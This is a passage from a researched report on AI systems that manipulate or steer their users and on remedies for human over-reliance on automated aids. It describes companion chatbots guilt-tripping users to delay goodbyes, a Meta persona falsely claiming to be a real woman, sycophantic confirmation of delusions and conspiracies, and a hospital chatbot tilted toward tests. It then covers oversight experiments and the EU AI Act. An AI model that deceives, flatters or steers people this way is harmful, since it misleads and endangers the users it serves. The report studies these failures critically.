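About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. One-fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others hinted at something worth staying for, pressed the user with questions, or role-played physically restraining the user, such as by grabbing their arm.

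De Freitas and colleagues tested these tactics by having 1,161 US adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a prewritten goodbye. People who got a polite goodbye in return stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The least effective of the five tactics, a plea not to leave because the chatbot needed the user, still kept people for 42 seconds.

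Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to send more messages in response to all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the person had answered a manipulative message. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

The experiment is strong evidence that the tactics can work against a person's stated wish, although participants lost less than a minute and a half. It is less clear who chose the tactics. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference between Flourish and the other apps to what each was designed for, but one wellness app is a weak basis for comparison. Users create the characters on some of the apps, and a language model playing a devoted partner may produce a clingy reply without anyone asking for it. An instruction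 to delay goodbyes would be better evidence that a company chose the tactics, as would records that it kept a version of its chatbot because that version lengthened sessions.

The tactics are also hardly covert. Someone who reads "Please don't leave, I need you!" can see that the chatbot is trying to keep them there. These tactics fit Klenk's definition of manipulation best.

### A chatbot that claimed to be a real woman

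Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired man in New Jersey with cognitive impairments, exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot made by Meta. A Reuters investigation, carried by RNZ (2025), quotes the transcript, in which the chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. His family tried to stop him from going. IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* reports that he collapsed in a car park on the way, injuring his head and neck, and that Meta declined to comment on the circumstances. He died three days later, as The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm* also reports.

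The transcript is strong evidence that the chatbot deceived him about the most important fact in the conversation, and he acted on the false belief. The deception was dangerous, but the transcript does not show why the chatbot wrote what it did. A model playing a flirtatious character might invite someone over because the invitation fits the role, and it is hard to see who would have gained from his journey. The case is therefore weaker evidence that the chatbot was steering him towards an aim.

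This account comes from journalists, and courts have established little about similar cases. By 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records published by an app maker.

In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.ai, in 2024, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling did not decide whether her allegations were true. The parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a finding on what caused the boy's death. The company filed for bankruptcy that month. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion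 Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that it had faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and had serious revenue problems.

Other families alleged that the company's chatbots had psychologically manipulated and isolated children. A settlement does not establish whether these allegations are true.

### What conversation logs show

Individual cases cannot show how common such conversations are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, looked for signs of weakened judgement in 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025.

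The researchers looked for three risks: that a conversation could give the user false beliefs, that the user was handing moral judgements to the AI, and that the user was handing over decisions that should reflect their own values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious intent. A stronger Claude model then rated each risk in the remaining conversations as absent, mild, moderate or severe. For example, the risk of false beliefs was severe if Claude had confirmed a delusion or provided fabricated information.

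The model also looked for signs of actual harm in conversations with a moderate or severe risk, such as a user who reported acting on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written:

| Finding | Share of all conversations | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

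The risks were much more common in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Even very low rates can affect many people. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of false beliefs.

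The false beliefs usually started with the user, who brought Claude a suspicion or a grand idea, asked for confirmation and got it. In some conversations, Claude agreed that everyday events proved the user was the target of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users sent and then regretted, saying things like "it wasn't me". These cases are mostly sycophancy combined with heavy reliance. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether Claude was pursuing an aim, and a user who asks for a message and sends it has not necessarily been manipulated.

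In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because people who believe something false don't know to complain. Ratings were well below average where users seemed to have acted against their values, and many of those users had expressed regret.

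The high ratings fit OpenAI's explanation of its sycophantic update. However, when Sharma and colleagues selected among Claude's replies using a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, the share of risky replies did not change much.

These rates are rough. When people checked the model's ratings, over 95% were within one level of their own, but severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate could distort the estimate. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The study also had no data on what users did after a conversation ended, so it probably missed many who acted on bad advice. Among conversations that users rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people who leave ratings may have changed over that time.

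*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families reported it. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

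These percentages cannot be compared with Anthropic's, since they count messages from people chosen because something had gone wrong. Without similar logs from unharmed users, it is also unclear how unusual that much sycophancy is. Claims of sentience and expressions of romantic interest were more common in longer conversations, perhaps because they keep people talking or because they emerge after people have talked for a long time.

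*DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots by having them continue parts of real conversations from 18 such users. It found that current models still behave in ways associated with delusions. The test can compare models fairly because they all continue the same conversations, but it cannot show how often ordinary users would see this behaviour.

### A chatbot that changed what doctors prescribed

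Logs record what a chatbot wrote, but they can't show what would have happened without it. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) could measure a medical chatbot's effect because they randomised access to it at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. Half of the patients who booked online with participating physicians received a link to the chatbot before their appointment. The analysis covers 11,666 visits.

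Patients with access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription (the average was 87%) and 2.7 points more likely to have diagnostic tests (the average was 23%). Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it. If the offer affected only those who used the chatbot, prescriptions fell by about 27 points among users and testing rose by about 16. The effects were larger with physicians who said they found patients' outside medical knowledge very helpful.

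The changes matched the chatbot's advice. It attached a warning to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests without a warning 94.5% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned testing in 8.5% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned it in 58.2% of its replies.

The researchers found this tilt afterwards in the conversation logs and had not chosen it themselves. A start-up had adapted a general-purpose language model for the hospital, and Chen and colleagues do not publish the model's instructions. They attribute the tilt to developers' fear of legal liability, since a harmful drug recommendation could lead to a lawsuit, while someone else bears the cost of an unnecessary test. OpenAI's published guidelines list protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among their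 objectives.

When Chen and colleagues put the same patient questions to six well-known models, all six recommended tests far more freely than medicines. The share of medicines they recommended without a warning ranged from 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues argue that a range this wide must reflect developers' choices, because the medical evidence is the same for everyone. That is plausible, but some of the range comes from wording, since GPT-4o often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" a drug and the researchers counted this as a recommendation.

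The tilt in the chatbot's advice could also have an innocent explanation. There are good medical reasons for a chatbot that cannot examine a patient to warn against taking antibiotics without advice and to suggest a test that a doctor would have to order.

The chatbot's screen displayed a general disclaimer that it did not replace professional medical advice, but Chen and colleagues report no notice that its advice was biased against medicines and in favour of tests. The hospital's physicians did not know about the experiment, although most surveyed patients who had used the chatbot said they had told their physician about the chatbot.

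Advice can push people in one direction and still be legitimate. A leaflet that warns against unnecessary antibiotics is open about its aim, and its reasons concern the reader's health. Guidance becomes manipulation when it steers people for someone else's benefit and they have no way to tell. The hospital chatbot gave medical reasons that patients could discuss with a doctor, but no patient could see the overall pattern in its advice from a single conversation. One test is whether the advice would have been the same if the developer had faced no legal risk. If not, the advice was shaped partly to protect a company, and patients should have been told.

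The trial cannot settle this because it did not test a second chatbot that gave more balanced advice. Some of the effect may have come from patients arriving better informed. It is also unclear whether patients were worse off. Total spending did not change significantly, patients with access were no more likely to return within two weeks, and doctors in China are known to overprescribe antibiotics.

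### Whose aim the products served

Influence and aim need separate evidence, and most of these cases are much stronger on one than on the other. Practice Fusion's opioid alert is a useful comparison:

| Case | Evidence of influence on people | Evidence of an aim they did not share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update | Limited; no data on what users did | Moderate; training partly rewarded approval |
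| Companion apps | Strong, from an experiment; small effect | Moderate; longer use pays, but nobody has shown that the companies chose the tactics |
| Big sis Billie | Strong, for one person | Weak |
| Claude conversations | Moderate; depends on what users wrote | Weak; mostly agreement with users' own ideas |
| Hospital chatbot | Strong, from a randomised trial | Weak to moderate; the liability motive is an inference |
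| Practice Fusion's alert | Fairly strong, from prescribing data | Strong; the company admitted it |

Practice Fusion's alert is the clearest case here of a professional decision aid steering its users, but it steered them towards a drug company's goal. None of the six cases shows a system pursuing its own goal.

Evidence about a chatbot as strong as Practice Fusion's admission would include the operator's instructions, the training rewards and the results that persuaded the company to release it. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed some of this after its update failed publicly. A company that profits from a chatbot steering people, and gets no complaints, has much less reason to disclose it.

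## Tests of remedies, and the rules on human oversight

People who use an automated aid can rarely inspect how it works or whose interests it serves, so they rely heavily on their own ability to notice bad advice. Researchers have tried to improve that ability with training, explanations, warnings and changes to the order of work. Most of their experiments used aids that made errors but had no aim of their own.

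### Training, and practice with failures

In Skitka's experiment with crews and solo students, the students received one of three kinds of training before they flew. The first group was told that they could check the monitor's instructions against the gauges, and the second that they must. The third learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. The groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, respectively. Skitka found that only the training on automation bias significantly reduced this number. That training did not reduce omission errors, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen reduced neither kind of error.

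According to both the NASA report and the journal article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, the training reduced only commission errors. One summary says it reduced omission errors in students, but the NASA report's version is almost certainly right because it includes the averages and the statistical test.

The best-trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions shortly after a lesson on the subject. Skitka does not report whether they also rejected more of the correct instructions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which fits these results if "prevent" means "eliminate". The Pakistani doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course also showed automation bias. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, holding pilots accountable made no significant difference.

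People may learn more from experiencing a failure than from hearing about one. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that announced faults, diagnosed them and proposed repairs. All the students heard that the aid could fail, but for half of them it also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training.

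In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked that fault too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. The groups were tiny, with about 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11 overlooking the fault. When the aid later missed another fault, only 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked it, presumably because by then both groups had seen the aid fail.

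The practice did not help with wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students acted on it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those students had opened all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful while the aid was silent. Training therefore seems to work only for the kind of failure it includes. Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the day of the training, so their experiment cannot show whether the effect would last through months in which the aid worked reliably.

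### Explanations that are easy to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that whether an AI system's explanation exposes its mistakes depends on how much effort the explanation saves. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which exit led out of a maze. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

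On small and medium mazes, highlighting the route did not detectably change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On large mazes, which took much longer to solve, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Written directions such as "left, left, up" were harder to check, and people given them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people given no explanation. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

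Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In a simple version of this idea, a check is worthwhile if

chance that the aid is wrong × value of catching an error > effort of checking

Suppose catching an error is worth ten minutes of someone's time. Checking the aid is then worthwhile if it takes less than two minutes when the aid is wrong in 20% of cases, or less than six seconds when it is wrong in 1%. A good explanation can make checking fast enough to meet the limit, but the limit shrinks as the aid becomes more accurate.

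Mazes suit this remedy unusually well because a route through a wall is obviously wrong. A heatmap, which shows where on a mammogram the AI suspects cancer, is much harder to check. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to read 15 mammography examinations with an AI suggestion for each breast. Of the 30 suggestions, 8 were wrong. Some radiologists could open a heatmap, and others could also open a list of features such as the shape and density of a mass. In a second study, radiologists first watched videos about AI's strengths, its pitfalls or both. Neither the explanations nor the videos did much to stop them following wrong suggestions.

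Language models produce fluent explanations for wrong answers as easily as for right ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, describes a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Over-reliance was lower when the answer cited sources or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, both of which give the user something to check.

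### Answering before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people think before they can accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs of this kind, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. In one design, they answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The comparison group immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time.

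The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace:

| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity, out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not significantly raise overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, people using these designs answered about 67% of questions correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. The extra thinking therefore seems to have led them to reject some good advice. If the AI had been wrong in only 5% of cases and these rates had stayed the same, the forcing designs would have reduced overall accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points. This rough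 estimate suggests that forcing people to think is most useful when the aid is often wrong or its errors are especially harmful.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so their experiment doesn't show that having people answer before they see the system's suggestion works better than the other two. People found the forcing designs more complex. When the suggestions were wrong, they tended to do worst with the systems they liked and trusted most. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction could easily pick one that encouraged over-reliance.

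*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested whether doctors do better when they see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. In the trial, 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, which then compared the two analyses and criticised both. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% with conventional resources before they saw the AI's analysis.

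The doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. Among the doctors who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis raised these scores in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%. Answering first took slightly longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631, but this difference was not significant in the main analysis.

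These results do not show that answering first fails to protect against automation bias. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so deferring to it was usually a good policy. The researchers did find a weakness in the procedure. When doctors answered first, the system received their answers before it produced its supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. The system should produce its answer before it receives the doctor's, but show it only after the doctor has answered.

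### Confidence displays and warnings

An aid could also signal when its advice is uncertain. Language models often state wrong answers without hedging, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people take unhedged statements as confident. It suggests training models to express their uncertainty accurately, in words or as scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier studies in which such signals helped people identify unreliable advice and reduced over-reliance.

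The signals do not always help. One comparison group in Buçinca's experiment also saw a confidence percentage whenever the AI was uncertain, but did no better than the group that saw only an explanation. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, and some participants became more confident after making a poor choice about whether to rely on the advice.

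A general disclaimer applies equally to good and bad answers, so it can lower trust without helping anyone tell them apart. A confidence score can help, but only if it is lower for wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, money and feedback together made people better at telling right advice from wrong, though users at work rarely get such prompt feedback.

### Remedies against a system that steers

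Explanations and confidence scores come from the system itself, so an assistant with a hidden aim can argue persuasively for its preferred option and express doubt about the alternatives. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations misled people more than unexplained wrong verdicts did, so adding explanations could make a system that steers its users more dangerous. Practice with failures may not help much either, because a system can be reliable on everything users check and steer them only where they cannot check.

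Having people answer before they see the system's advice gives them a view of their own to compare with it, and this remedy does not depend on the system's honesty. But in the trials by Sabour and Akbulut, the assistants changed many people's minds even though everyone had stated a view first.

Studies have tested disclosure and specific requests more directly. Labelling sponsored books did little to reduce the assistant's influence on buyers, while asking for a table of all the options sharply reduced sponsored flight recommendations. The request probably worked better because it revealed the missing facts, whereas a label leaves customers to guess how much to discount the sales pitch.

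An independent second source can also supply missing facts. If two systems each give bad advice in 10 of 100 cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only about one of the 100. If the same sponsor has influenced both, they could be wrong in the same 10. The Royal Majesty's hourly plots show why independence matters, but not how much a separate source would help against an assistant that argues back.

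Developers and regulators can test for steering before release. For example, they can request the same flight many times, changing only which airline is the sponsor, and see whether the recommendation changes. But testers find only what they think to look for. OpenAI's release tests in 2025 did not measure sycophancy, and the model that Williams and colleagues trained behaved badly mainly with the few users who rewarded it.

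Audits of real conversations can reveal patterns that no single user could see, such as the hospital chatbot's tendency to favour tests over medicines. However, auditors need access to private logs, and they find the problem only after people have received the advice. Release tests and audits have both detected steering, but this does not show that they reduced harm. To show that, researchers would have to compare these products with similar ones that nobody tested or audited.

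### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also enable those people "to remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that they know of no earlier EU law that names one.

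Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the explicit duty on automation bias falls only on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. The deployer controls other causes of the bias, such as workload and the working environment. They also argue that a provider who only puts a notice in the manual would not meet the duty, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

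Skitka's experiment gives this part of the law some support, since the lesson on automation bias reduced commission errors. A sentence in a manual would probably reduce them less.

The duty will also be hard to enforce. One wrong decision does not prove automation bias, and people may disagree about the right answer in some cases, such as whether a shortlist of job applicants is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine how the organisation arranged its oversight and how quickly people approved decisions. They also warn that a provider worried about fines might encourage users to overrule the system too often. The deployer and the people affected would then be harmed when users rejected good advice.

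These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act's ban on certain manipulative techniques has applied since February 2025 and is not limited to high-risk systems. Article 5 prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An assistant that steered doctors towards dangerous treatments would probably meet that test, but selling a traveller an overpriced flight probably would not be harmful enough. The ban covers techniques that distort behaviour even if that was not their objective,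 but the word "purposefully" leaves room for dispute when the manipulation came from training and nobody intended it.

### Whether oversight can make matters worse

Ben Green's more basic objection, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), is that people cannot reliably perform the oversight such policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, make flawed systems look legitimate, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm, which may instead be blamed on the person overseeing the system.

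The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy authority, shares part of this concern. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that adding a person does not by itself improve decisions and must not be a way to deflect accountability. One of its examples is the algorithm that the exam regulator Ofqual used to set British students' grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and an external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

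The EDPS proposes that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions. This is a sensible precaution because the organisation could no longer defend a weak system by pointing to the person who approves its output. The EDPS also recommends confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision, but the experiments suggest neither is dependable on its own.

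One reply to Green is that oversight sometimes works. The Allegheny County workers caught many cases in which the tool had underestimated the risk to a child. Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of Article 14 suggests another reply. If the law required an organisation to show that human review was effective, it could not use a human reviewer to justify a system without that evidence. This reply accepts much of Green's argument. It depends on organisations testing their oversight, for instance by inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, and on regulators being willing to stop a system when the reviewers fail.

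### Liability and the pressure to agree with AI

An overseer also needs to be able to disagree with the system without being punished. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported in November that doctors who overrule AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice case. The main evidence is an experiment with mock jurors, which Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) dates to June 2025.

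Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, reports that more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a scan. In the first case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, half did when AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% did when AI had found it. In the second case, the radiologist missed a lung cancer, and 78.7% sided with the patient when AI had found it.

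Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of jurors who sided with the patient fell from half to a third. Courts could therefore reduce some of the pressure on radiologists by allowing evidence of the AI's error rate.

In a later experiment with the brain-bleed case, the radiologist again rejected a correct AI warning. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. A second reading would use up some of the time hospitals hope to save with AI. The researchers did not test whether a second reading also helps when the AI misses the problem, according to the medical journal AJMC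 (2026).

Participants judged invented cases individually, whereas real juries hear experts and deliberate. But the pressure on doctors is plausible because the legal risk is lopsided. A doctor who wrongly overrules a warning may end up in court, while rightly overruling one usually only spares a patient an unnecessary test. The legally safest course is therefore to follow up every warning, even when the doctor thinks the patient is healthy. Bernstein, who led the research, calls this defensive medicine and warns of higher costs and more anxious patients.

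In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A shield that protected only doctors who followed the AI could worsen automation bias, because it would give them another reason to defer to it. A law meant to support independent judgement would also have to protect a doctor who had examined the evidence, recorded a good reason for disagreeing with the AI and turned out to be wrong.
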